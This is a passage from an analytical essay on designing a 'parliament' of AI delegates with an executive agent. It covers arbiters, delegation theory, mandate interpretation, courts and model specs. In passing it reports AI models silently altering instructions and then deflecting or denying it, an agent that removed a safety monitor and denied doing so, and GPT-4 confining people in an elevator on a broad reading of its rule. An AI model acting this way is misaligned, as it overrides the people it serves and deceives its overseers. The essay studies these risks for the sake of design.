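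Schneider used to argue that the layer controlling a community's servers had to be deterministic, because otherwise power shifts to whoever has the technical skills. Social.coop, a social media server governed by its members, is an example. Its technical team is supposed to implement the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. This can happen without any hostility, since the team consists of volunteers on small stipends.

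Deterministic software was hard to build, and few communities adopted it. People also gamed the organisations that ran on it, because they could see from the clear rules exactly what they could get away with. Schneider now thinks that each community might do better with an AI agent that follows a constitution written in plain language. The constitution could explain the spirit of the rules as well as their letter, and people without technical skills could write it. Schneider bases this view on experience with small communities and on watching recent AI agents, and reports no trial of the idea.

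Schneider suggests, among other safeguards, a supermajority vote that can override the agent. In a divided parliament, this would be a weaker check than a simple majority vote, because requiring more votes to correct the agent widens the gridlock interval.

### An arbiter that adds up scores

With an arbiter, the delegates influence each action directly and don't need to write a rule in advance or trust an agent's judgement. The idea comes from robotics. In Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (*DAMN*, 1997), separate modules, each handling a task such as avoiding obstacles or following a road, vote on where a vehicle should go. Each module gives every possible steering command a score between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies each score by its module's weight, adds up the results for each command and, after some smoothing, steers in the direction with the highest total.

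If one module commands a pass to the left of a tree and another commands a pass to the right, the average of their commands leads straight into the tree. Having the modules score every possible command avoids this, because both give that direction a low score.

The modules can also work at different speeds. One can vote ten times a second while a route planner votes once every ten seconds, and the arbiter uses the latest scores from each. This would suit a parliament whose delegates think more slowly than the system has to act, though the arbiter might act on outdated scores.

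An arbiter that follows a formula has no discretion, but the formula can still depart from a vote. Suppose each delegate scores every possible percentage for the region, and the score drops by the distance between that percentage and the one the delegate wants. The total score is highest at 50, which also won the vote. If the score drops by the square of the distance instead, the total is highest at 45.5, the average of the percentages the delegates want. The arbiter would then drift 4.5 points from the vote while working as designed.

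Delegates could also gain influence by scoring options with larger numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) demonstrates this with simulated trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. The agent adds up scores from utilitarianism and deontology, weighted by its credence in each. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten changed the agent's choices, even though deontology still ranked the options the same way.

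Their remedy is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This removes the advantage a theory gets from using large numbers, but it makes the result depend on which actions are on the list. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" action that both theories reject. The scores below are for a case with five people on the main track.

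| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the agent has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and faces only this decision. Without the doomsday action, the standard deviations are 2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so the gap between diverting and doing nothing is two standard deviations for each theory. The agent diverts the trolley because utilitarianism has more weight. With the doomsday action, the standard deviations rise to about 140 and 4.5. The gap shrinks to 0.03 standard deviations for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology, so the agent does nothing. In a parliament with an arbiter, whoever writes the list of actions could therefore change the result by adding an action nobody wants.

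Ecoffet and Lehman also tried giving each theory a budget of votes. The doomsday action then made no difference, but in a problem with three options the agent ignored the obvious compromise and chose the option ranked highest by the theory with more credence. Compromise reappeared only occasionally, and only when each theory was trained without information about which opponent it would face.

### Delegates who plan as if they were in charge

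An arbiter also needs scores that reflect what will happen after the action. Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) studies an arbiter whose sub-agents learn their scores by trial and error. Each sub-agent has its own measure of reward. Its Q-value for an action is the total reward it expects if the system takes that action now and then carries on. The arbiter picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

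The difficulty is in predicting how the system will carry on. In a common method called Q-learning, the sub-agent estimates an action's value as

immediate reward + γ × the highest of its own Q-values in the next situation,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This would be right if the sub-agent chose the next action. But the arbiter chooses it, so the sub-agent overvalues actions that prepare for moves it will never get to make. Another method, Sarsa, replaces the highest Q-value with the Q-value of the action that the system actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars found that the arbiter reaches the best overall policy if every sub-agent uses Sarsa, and falls short of it if they use Q-learning.

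*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how bad the result can be. In a simple example, two advisers have different goals, and the system can either pursue one of them, which ends the task, or wait. Each goal is worth 1 to its own adviser and nothing to the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Pursuing either goal gets a total score of 1. Waiting gets 0.9 from each adviser, because each expects the system to pursue its own goal next, so the total is 1.8. The system therefore waits, and because the scores are the same at every step, it waits forever. Adding some randomness doesn't help, since the two goals don't have to be equally valuable for this to happen. The system gets stuck whenever γ is larger than each goal's share of their combined value.

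In a parliament, this could look like patience. Each group would keep supporting postponements of the region's boundary because it believes the next decision will go its way.

The same mistake can leave an action half finished. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, the agent can save the people on the track by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but it first has to lie to a guard. Lying carries no penalty under the utilitarian theory, which votes strongly for it on the assumption that the push will follow. The deontological theory then wins the vote on whether to push. The agent has lied and saved nobody, which is worse than doing nothing by deontological standards and no better by utilitarian ones. With a version of Sarsa, this outcome disappeared apart from rare training errors. An arbiter for the region could similarly clear a strip of forest for a road and then decide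 not to build it.

Delegates can avoid these mistakes only if they can predict the arbiter. Laroche and colleagues tried having advisers assume instead that all future actions are random. In a game resembling Pac-Man, the system was then bad at collecting fruit near the ghosts, because random moves there looked too dangerous. Advisers that predicted the arbiter's real choices scored well, even with noise. This rules out combining an arbiter with Newberry and Ord's hidden voting rule, because delegates who believed that a lottery made the decisions would mispredict what happens next.

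Russell and Zimdars's guarantee also covers only the sum of the rewards. One reason for having a parliament was to avoid adding up the values of different moral theories. An arbiter is therefore better suited to questions where the delegates already accept a common scale, such as which route for a road around the protected land is cheapest, than to deciding how much land to protect.

### An agent that uses judgement

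An agent can respond to events that neither the code nor the list of actions covers. If a river floods part of the protected half, the agent can redraw the boundary the same day. The danger is that a single agent would then make the plan, carry it out and report on it.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing this work. Some models generate a variety of plans, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps with limited time and money, and independent monitors check the results and guide revisions. Because the plans pass from one component to another, they exist in a form that others can inspect. Very capable models could fill any of these roles.

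A parliament fits easily into this scheme, with the delegates choosing among the plans. Several models could each draw a map that protects 50 percent of the region. Critics would point out that one map protects mostly rock and marsh, and the delegates would pick another. An agent could then handle permits in one valley for a month, while a separate component compared satellite images with the map. The agent would still decide how to treat an unusual permit application, but it could not redraw the map of the whole region.

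Drexler recommends this arrangement for projects such as building a factory, which already involve many skills over a long period. For driving a car, a single fast agent may be efficient and cause no problems. Readers mainly objected that the process might be too slow to deal with a dangerous AI that had no such constraints, and that the system as a whole can go wrong even when each component behaves well, for example because components compete for larger budgets. Another reader replied that logs would expose a deceptive model and people would stop using it, and guessed that the extra models would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Neither side offered experimental evidence.

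The reply works only if the models make different mistakes. If one model draws the map, criticises it and monitors the result, it may count plantations as undeveloped all three times. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this weakness in one of their own checks, which compares the answers of several agents repeating the same important task. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same errors. A designer who separates the roles should therefore also use models from different developers, as Ruan and Zhang suggest.

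### Delegates who sign every action

The last design removes the executive and requires signatures from a set number of delegates for every action. AgentCity similarly requires at least five human judges to take part, so that honest judges keep a majority even if two are faulty. But Ruan and Zhang use this panel to freeze agents, impose penalties and change the constitution, and leave routine actions to software and agents.

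The gridlock model shows what would happen if routine actions needed signatures too. Suppose that 80 percent of the region is undeveloped, the parliament votes to keep 50 percent undeveloped, and each step of development needs 51 signatures. The 40 delegates who want 20 percent and the 35 who want 50 will sign every step down to 50. After that only the 40 will sign, so development stops at the level the parliament chose.

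Now suppose that only 20 percent is undeveloped and the vote for 50 means restoring land. Sixty delegates will sign, but if the rule requires 67 signatures, the region stays at 20 percent despite the vote. The same range of outcomes can survive as with an executive, but the signature rule protects whatever already exists instead of what the executive prefers. Setting the requirement at 50 or below would be worse, because opposing groups could each sign their own actions. With a requirement of 40, the delegates who want 20 percent could clear forest without anyone else's agreement.

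Co-signing also makes it difficult to keep a bargain. Suppose 80 percent of the region is undeveloped and 20 percent of the income is paid out locally when the delegates make the earlier deal to move both figures to 50 percent. Seventy-five delegates sign the change in land use. When the payments come up for signature, the 65 who want a payout of only 20 percent have no reason to sign. An executive bound by the whole package would carry out both halves. Without such an executive, the delegates have to sign everything in advance, which amounts to writing a fixed program.

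A small panel could sign faster than the full parliament but might not represent it. If the system draws five delegates at random and needs three signatures, delegates who want 20 percent will have a majority on the panel 31 percent of the time. They could approve actions that most of the parliament opposes. Co-signing by the full parliament therefore makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as felling an old forest, where waiting does little harm.

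### When discretion is worth granting

Choosing between a fixed program and an agent with judgement means comparing two kinds of error. A program can't adjust to unforeseen circumstances, while an agent can but may follow its own preferences when it does. In *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010), the principal should delegate if, on average, it would prefer the agent's result to that of its own best uninformed decision.

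Suppose the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the result and what the principal wants. A fixed rule aims at exactly what the principal wants, but unforeseen circumstances push the result up or down with a standard deviation of s, so the average loss is s². An informed agent corrects for the circumstances but always lands a distance b from what the principal wants, so the loss is b². The principal therefore gains from granting discretion when the agent's bias, b, is smaller than s.

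In the region, a fixed boundary might be meant to protect 50 percent, but floods, old mining rights and survey errors make the result vary around that target with a standard deviation of 20 points. The available agent adjusts for these and delivers 60 percent every time. For delegates who want 50 percent, the agent's bias is 10 points, well below the boundary's standard deviation of 20. Delegates who want a different percentage also have to count the distance between it and 50.

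| Delegates | Figure they want | Average squared loss, fixed rule | Squared loss, agent | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 900 + 400 = 1,300 | 1,600 | Fixed rule |
| 35 | 50 | 0 + 400 = 400 | 100 | Agent |
| 25 | 80 | 900 + 400 = 1,300 | 400 | Agent |

Discretion wins by 60 votes to 40. Of the 60, 35 accept the bias to get reliable results, and the other 25 welcome it. A vote to grant discretion is therefore poor evidence that the delegates consider the executive faithful.

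If granting discretion required 67 votes, this agent would be rejected, but one that delivered 40 would be approved with 75 votes. All 100 delegates would support an agent that delivered anything from 44 to 56, so reducing an agent's bias from 10 points to 6 would make the vote unanimous.

The test can mislead when the executive makes many similar decisions. Suppose there are ten regions with unrelated surprises, and the delegates care about the average share protected. The fixed rule's errors partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 6. The agent's bias of 10 is the same everywhere and doesn't cancel. The delegates who want 50 would now prefer the fixed rule, and with these figures would prefer it for any number of regions above four. If they care about each region separately, because each has its own wildlife to protect, the agent remains the better choice.

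The test also assumes that the agent sees the circumstances perfectly. If its results vary with standard deviation t, its loss is b² + t². A known bias matters less, because the parliament can ask for 40 to get 50, at least if the agent doesn't anticipate the correction. A harder problem is that the delegates may not know b or s. They can estimate s from how past rules turned out, but estimating b requires testing the agent, and an agent that wants discretion has a reason to look unbiased during the tests.

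In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) ask how people can tell, under uncertainty, when an AI system's imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegation. Like the test, they weigh misaligned values against other considerations. This suggests choosing between a program and an agent separately for each class of actions. Collecting fees from developers involves few surprises, so even a small bias in an agent would outweigh the benefit of its discretion, and a program should do it. Redrawing a boundary after a flood involves many surprises, so an agent with a moderate bias may be worth having.

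### Whether to choose the closest agent

If the parliament does want an agent, the obvious choice is the one whose aims are closest to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It follows from the test when the candidates are all fully informed and differ only in their bias, because the least biased candidate then causes the smallest loss.

Evidence from government is mixed on whether legislatures delegate more to agencies that share their goals. Researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so most studies check whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls the executive. According to Jo, a study of important US laws passed since the Second World War found that Congress delegated less under divided government, but a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such connection.

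The theory also has exceptions. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, argue that the literature has rarely gone beyond a core set of standard assumptions. According to Jo, they show that the principle can fail if agents differ in ability or aren't fully informed. For example, an agent with a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 15 in its results has an average squared loss of 250, while one with a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a loss of only 125. A parliament choosing between language models should therefore not default to one that is closer to its views but much less competent.

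*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) finds that the principle can also fail for small changes in bias when only a finite number of circumstances can arise and the agent's bias is in a middle range. This could matter for software that sorts every situation into a few categories.

Jo's own exception concerns executives made up of several parts. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes a first decision, and a boss can change it only at some cost. Suppose the executive is a coordinating model that has another model draw its maps. The map-drawing model prefers to protect 30 percent, and redoing a map takes enough work that the coordinator accepts anything within 10 points of its own preference. If the coordinator's preference is 50 percent, like the parliament's, the map-drawing model will submit 40 and the coordinator will accept it. If the coordinator's preference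 is 60, the map-drawing model has to submit 50, so the parliament gets what it voted for by choosing a coordinator that disagrees with it.

This works only if the map-drawing model takes into account how the coordinator will react. If it draws every map at 30 regardless, a coordinator with a target of 50 will reject the map and redo it at 50, and one with a target of 60 will redo it at 60. In that case, the closer coordinator is better. Before choosing a coordinator for its values, a designer needs to know whether the models working under it adapt to what it will accept.

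## Writing mandates and settling what they mean

Even a carefully chosen executive has to decide what its mandate means, and it can drift by choosing a convenient reading without disobeying anyone. Suppose the region covers 700 square kilometres, including 200 of rock and marsh where nobody could build. The delegates argued about the other 500 and meant to keep half of that land undeveloped. But the mandate the executive received reads "keep half the region undeveloped", which at least four different maps would satisfy.

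| Reading of "half the region" | Usable land protected | Share of the usable land |
|---|---|---|
| Half the total area, counting rock and marsh | 150 km² | 30% |
| Half the usable land | 250 km² | 50% |
| Half the total area, all of it usable land | 350 km² | 70% |
| Half the usable land, on average over a century | 150 km² for 50 years, then 350 km² | 30%, then 70% |

An executive that prefers 30 percent can count the rock and marsh, add 150 square kilometres of usable land, and truthfully report that half the region is undeveloped. It can also average over a century, starting at 30 percent and promising to restore land after 50 years, when the old forest will be long gone. An executive with no preference might also count the rock and marsh, simply because land records list total areas.

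Sixty delegates would object to 30 percent. Even if 51 votes can order the executive back to its mandate, the executive can reply that it never departed from it, and somebody has to decide which reading of the mandate is right. Nobody has tried this with a working parliament of delegates, so the evidence on how to do it comes from real statutes and from tests in which language models applied written rules.

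### Why no mandate can be complete

The delegates could write a more precise mandate that specifies usable land, protected from today. They would still have to decide whether a managed forest, a footpath or a meadow above a mine counts as undeveloped. Ten such yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different readings, and each answer introduces new words that also need definitions.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing terms for the foreseeable ones takes time, and a court can't always verify which circumstance has arisen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this argument to AI. The goals that designers give a machine are incomplete in the same way, so a machine that pursues exactly what they wrote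 can do something they never wanted. If an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way, the worker walks round it. The contract works because law and shared customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same law and customs.

A parliamentary AI has less of that structure to draw on. Its delegates represent value systems that disagree about what matters, so an executive can't assume they share the customs that would supply a mandate's missing terms. A delegate who cares about wildlife and one who cares about income would probably supply different terms.

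Delegates may also leave a gap on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ambiguous drafting helps legislators reach agreement, since each can vote for the meaning they prefer. Suppose that the whole region stays undeveloped unless 80 of the 100 delegates agree to open it. A motion to protect half the usable land gets only 75 votes, because the other 25 delegates want 80 percent protected and would rather protect all of it than half. A motion to protect "half the region" could pass unanimously if those 25 expect it to mean 70 percent of the usable land. If the executive then decides it means 30 percent, the result is 50 points from what they want, while blocking the motion would have left them 20 points away.

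McCubbins reports a similar criticism of the US Congress, on a larger scale. Critics say that Congress, under public pressure over a problem such as unsafe food or drugs, has often failed to agree on a solution and set up another agency instead. A vague mandate likewise lets the parliament act without resolving its disagreement, which the executive must then settle.

### How much detail legislatures write

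*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) shows when legislators tolerate vagueness, using 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. It measures the discretion in each law as the share of main provisions that gave authority to the executive branch, reduced according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as reporting requirements and time limits. Congress left less discretion when the president came from the other party, and more when the subject was technically complex.

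In *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) used a simpler measure, the number of words in a law, assuming that longer laws on the same subject leave officials less discretion. They compared laws on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, across the states, and labour laws across 19 parliamentary democracies. Legislatures tended to write longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the professional capacity to draft them. They wrote shorter ones when they could control the agency by other means, such as a legislative veto over its rules. In the parliamentary democracies, minority and coalition governments produced more detailed laws than single-party majorities did, which suggests that partners who distrust one another's ministers specify more in law.

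Word counts are a rough measure, because a long law can consist of exceptions that contradict one another. Still, both studies suggest that delegates who distrust their executive will want detailed mandates. But a parliament split three ways has to agree on every detail, which gets harder the more the delegates disagree.

Detail also has to be something the executive can deliver. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, model a law as a range of acceptable results, for example "between 45 and 55 percent". An official aims at a figure, but the result misses it by a random error of up to Ω points. If the result falls outside the range, there is a chance γ that the legislature catches the official, who then pays a penalty δ. Courts or oversight may also bring the policy into line with the legislature's wishes whatever the official did, again with probability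 γ. Leaving out the president, who has a separate role in their model, and taking a penalty that is small compared with the errors, the furthest that any wording can move an official's aim is

γδ / [2(1 − γ)Ω].

Because Ω is in the denominator, officials who make larger errors are harder to steer. When errors are large, aiming closer to the permitted range only slightly reduces the chance of ending up outside it, so the official gains little by obeying. Suppose a penalty is just large enough to move an executive from 30 percent to 50 when its errors never exceed 20 points. If its errors could reach 40 points, the same penalty would move it only to 40 percent. Tightening the wording further can backfire, because an executive that decides compliance is not worth it will ignore the range and aim at 30.

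This applies to an executive that weighs penalties against its own preferences, which a machine may or may not do. But a designer should know how accurately the executive can hit a target before setting the mandate's range. If the range is narrower than the executive's errors, an honest executive will regularly break the mandate by accident, and the delegates will have trouble telling it from a dishonest one.

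Whoever drafts the rules can gain an advantage. McCubbins describes how Congress required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to contract out the writing of its safety rules, which cost more than the commission could fund, so only outside groups willing to pay for the work became the drafters. Delegates with spare computing time could gain the same advantage if a parliamentary AI left definitions to them. AgentCity instead gives the drafting to a component called the Codifier, which the delegates then have to trust.

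### How consistently models read the same rule

A study by He and colleagues measured how much language models can differ in their interpretations of the same rule. They took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic had published for its model Claude and rewrote each as a rule that a response must satisfy. Five open-source models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

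For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The figure was above 85 percent for a rule about recognising universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit. Many of these disagreements may have been four to one. The models were also mid-sized and are now well behind the best, and the rules were broad moral principles, vaguer than most mandates about land would be. Even so, replacing one model with another could change what a mandate means in practice without any vote.

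The models' differences followed a pattern. He and colleagues had each model judge cases under a narrow reading, which keeps to the text, and a broad one, which follows the rule's purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite answers, the researchers checked which answer the model had given without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though not on every rule. A broad reading can greatly enlarge an executive's job. In an earlier demonstration, He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator, under Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not let humans come to harm. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple inside the elevator to keep them safe.

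Telling the readers how to interpret a rule can reduce disagreement. Courts use canons, which are rules of thumb for interpreting legal texts. He and colleagues adapted ten of them, added the narrow and broad readings, and tried all 12 on the five rules that caused the most disagreement among the models, using 5,000 conversations. Giving no guidance produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement on every rule. But no canon worked equally well on all five. Many canons reduced disagreement about the rule against making unsupported assumptions about a user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. A designer would therefore need to test a canon on the kind of mandate it will apply to.

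Redrafting had a larger effect. Here a single model judged each case 12 times, once under each canon, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to bring the 12 answers closer together. In one version, the smaller model saw three difficult cases, proposed ten new wordings, and kept the one that caused the least disagreement, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In the other, He and colleagues trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for small edits. For each rule, the table gives the best redraft that most of the seven human reviewers thought had kept the rule's meaning. Disagreement runs from 0, when all 12 readings agree, to 1, when they split evenly.

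| What the original rule required | What the redraft required | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
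| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The score would be 0.413 if one reading in 12 dissented in every conversation. A score of 0.033 corresponds to one reading dissenting in about one conversation in 12.

The reductions are impressive, but all five redrafts seem to demand less than the originals. A duty to oppose torture became a ban on promoting it, which a response can satisfy by not mentioning torture. A requirement to minimise threats became one to prioritise reducing them. A drafter rewarded for agreement has an incentive to write undemanding rules, because readers rarely disagree about whether a response has met them. In the region, the rule "don't build on all of it" would produce near-perfect agreement but protect almost nothing.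 He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness to what the rule's makers intended.

The method is still useful if the delegates keep control of the wording. Before a vote, several models could apply the draft mandate to a few hundred invented cases, such as a managed forest or a flood. The delegates would see the cases where the models disagreed and could amend the draft. Because whoever chooses the wording decides some of the policy, the delegates should also vote on the amended version.

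### Who settles a disputed reading

Some disputes will arise anyway. Letting the executive settle them takes the least time and effort, and is probably the only practical option for trivial questions. But it gives the decision to the component whose faithfulness is in doubt, and the delegates may never learn that there was a question.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested how often language models change instructions without mentioning it. Fifteen models each received 145 clear, lawful office tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the other 13 models combined. In legal tasks, the closest to carrying out a mandate, the rate was 70.8 percent for the two Claude models and 19.9 percent for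 the rest.

Some of those changes may have improved the documents, but that hardly matters for a parliament, because its delegates disagree about what counts as an improvement and can't correct a change they don't know about. AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the changes, over four turns of conversation. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4 percent of cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20 percent. Routinely asking the executive whether it has changed anything would therefore catch many departures, but not all.

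The delegates could settle disputes themselves, since they have the authority and nobody could accuse them of usurping the parliament. But meeting uses resources and delays decisions. If a meeting is as bad for the delegates as a 2-point error in the protected share, and a wrong reading would cause a 20-point error, they should meet whenever the chance of a wrong reading exceeds 10 percent. The executive shouldn't estimate that chance, because it could avoid referral by claiming to be certain. A panel of other models could read the mandate independently and refer the dispute to the delegates whenever its members disagree. US workplace safety offers a precedent. McCubbins notes that Congress originally had one agency identify a hazard before another could regulate it.

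When a question of meaning is referred to them, delegates may also vote for the reading they like instead of the one they believe the parliament meant. The 40 delegates who want 20 percent would support counting rock and marsh, whatever they had understood the mandate to mean at the time. The other 60 would outvote them under a simple majority, but would fall short if settling a reading took 67 votes. Settling a reading should therefore take only a simple majority, as ordering the executive back to its mandate does.

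### A component that acts as a court

A third possibility is a court, a component that only rules on what a mandate means and neither votes nor carries out decisions. It could rely on the mandate's text, the record of the debate and its own earlier rulings. He et al. note that making constitutions for AI models leaves no such legislative record, but a parliament of software delegates could easily keep one.

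Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In one experiment alone, on canons, He and colleagues used about 1.6 million judgements by models. A court of five models could rule on a routine permit without a meeting of delegates, though it would be too slow for actions the executive must take within a fraction of a second.

The bigger problem is that the court becomes another agent with discretion. If reversing a ruling takes 67 votes, any ruling in the gridlock interval, between 20 and 50 percent, would stand, just as an action by the executive would. The parliament would then have replaced an executive that prefers 30 percent with a court that might prefer the same. Letting 51 delegates overturn a ruling solves this in the region example, but it makes the court less independent of the current majority.

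The court could also be wrong. If each of five judges misreads a mandate 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20 percent. The models that He and colleagues tested fall between these two cases, because they often disagreed but all leaned towards broad readings. The court should also run on a different model from the executive, or it will tend to agree with the executive's reading.

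He and colleagues list several methods legal systems use to limit what judges can do that would transfer to AI. A duty to follow earlier rulings makes later ones more predictable, though it also spreads an early mistake to every similar case. When two rules conflict, judges can use a ranking of laws to decide which applies. US courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague to guide anyone. A court inside a parliamentary AI could return a mandate that vague to the delegates instead of guessing what it means, and suspend irreversible action until they answer. That would also make it harder for delegates to pass a vague motion and hope for a favourable reading.

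The court would also need its own information. If the executive draws the maps and decides which facts to submit, the court could rule correctly on an inaccurate map. If only the executive could bring a case, readings that suit the executive would never reach the court. Letting any ten delegates bring a case would give even the smallest group in the example access, without requiring the court to hear every individual complaint.

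Mandates still need careful drafting, but a dependable court reduces that need. The legislatures Huber and Shipan studied wrote shorter laws when they had other means of control. A parliament with a good court could likewise write "half the usable land" and let the court decide later whether footpaths count.

### Whether to follow the old majority or the new one

By the time a dispute arises, the parliament may have changed. In a 1989 commentary on the political control of agencies, Horn and Shepsle distinguished two ways a policy can move away from the deal that created it. The agency can depart from what the legislators wanted, which is drift in the usual sense. Or a new coalition can take over the legislature and steer the agency away from the old deal, which is now known as coalitional drift. Measures against one can worsen the other. An agency that responds quickly to the legislature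 is less likely to follow its own preferences, but also easier for the next coalition to redirect.

Suppose the number of delegates who want 20 percent has grown from 40 to 55 since the vote, and it is unclear whether managed forests count as undeveloped. Counting them would reduce the wild land to 30 percent of the usable area. The majority that passed the mandate would have said no, and the present majority will say yes. Referring the question to the delegates therefore favours the present majority, whereas a court that relies on the old debate can favour the original one.

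Two good reasons favor following the original majority's reading. First, delegates make concessions in return for promises, and a promise is worth less if a later majority can reinterpret it. If there is a 40 percent chance that "50 percent" will come to mean 30 percent, the promise is worth 42 percent on average, and the delegates who want more protection will concede less to get it. Second, following the present majority's reading would let the executive choose when to ask for one. An executive that prefers 30 percent could wait to ask about managed forests until the seats had shifted.

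On the other side, He and colleagues cite the legal scholar William Eskridge, who argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes in light of present social, political and legal conditions. In a parliament, the strength of this argument depends on what the seats represent. It is stronger if they represent credences in moral theories, because a shift in seats may then reflect something the system has learned, and keeping the old meaning would preserve what it now regards as a mistake. The argument is weaker if the seats represent the shares of parties that merged their AIs, since the old meaning is part of what those parties agreed to.

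Even when changes in the seats reflect moral learning, it is better to bring in the new view by voting to amend the mandate than by reinterpreting it. A vote makes the policy change visible to everyone, has to meet whatever threshold the parties agreed, and lets the shrinking groups bargain for something in return. Reinterpreting the mandate bypasses all three. It is safer to interpret a mandate as the majority that passed it understood it, and to let the present majority amend it openly. If the record doesn't address a question because nobody thought of it, there is no earlier understanding to follow, and the delegates will have to decide afresh.

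### What an executive should do when its instructions run out

An executive also needs a rule to follow until someone settles the question. Two AI companies published contrasting approaches in the autumn of 2026 for models that serve people directly.

OpenAI relies mainly on judgement. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the October version asks them to understand people's intentions as well as their words. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need this to handle situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to satisfy all the plausible meanings, and ask for clarification where necessary. It may point out consequences the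 user has overlooked, but it must leave the decision to the user, even when it thinks it can predict how the user would choose after more thought.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, puts more weight on stopping, requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

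In the earlier case, a river floods part of the protected half. If the mandate fixes the boundary, an executive relying on judgement might conclude that the delegates cared about dry land and redraw the boundary, or ask them first. One that fails rather than break a rule would leave the boundary alone and report that it could no longer protect half. This failure has the advantage of being visible, but stopping favours whoever prefers the result of doing nothing. If the delegates can't get the votes to redraw the boundary, the 40 who want less protection benefit.

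The two approaches overlap more than this contrast suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the Model Spec also forbids the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. And a rule about failing still depends on interpretation. If an executive reads "half the region" as half the total area, it can choose rock and marsh as the protected half. No rule blocks that choice, so the executive never has to fail.

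Neither approach has much of a track record yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models don't fully follow the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Microsoft's draft is for models it hasn't developed yet.

Both would also need changes before they suited a parliament. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. Delegates have no such ranking. If the executive asks what the delegates would want on reflection, it will get a different answer from each of the three groups and have to choose among them, which the vote was supposed to prevent.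 The executive could use its judgement to notice that the mandate doesn't cover the flood and to take steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending new building permits near the river. It should wait for a ruling before clearing forest or permanently moving the boundary.

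## Limiting what the executive can do between votes

After a flood, an executive can suspend building permits near the river within a second. Before the delegates meet to discuss this, it could also move the boundary of the region's protected half, sell permits for the land this removed and let construction begin, so the delegates would be voting on a region it had already changed.

How far the executive can depart from its delegates' wishes depends on what it may do without a fresh vote. The evidence on limiting these powers comes from the US government, from organisations that carry out votes in software, and from one AI company's system for stopping its own models. Nobody has measured the effect of such limits in a parliamentary AI.

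### The advantage of acting first

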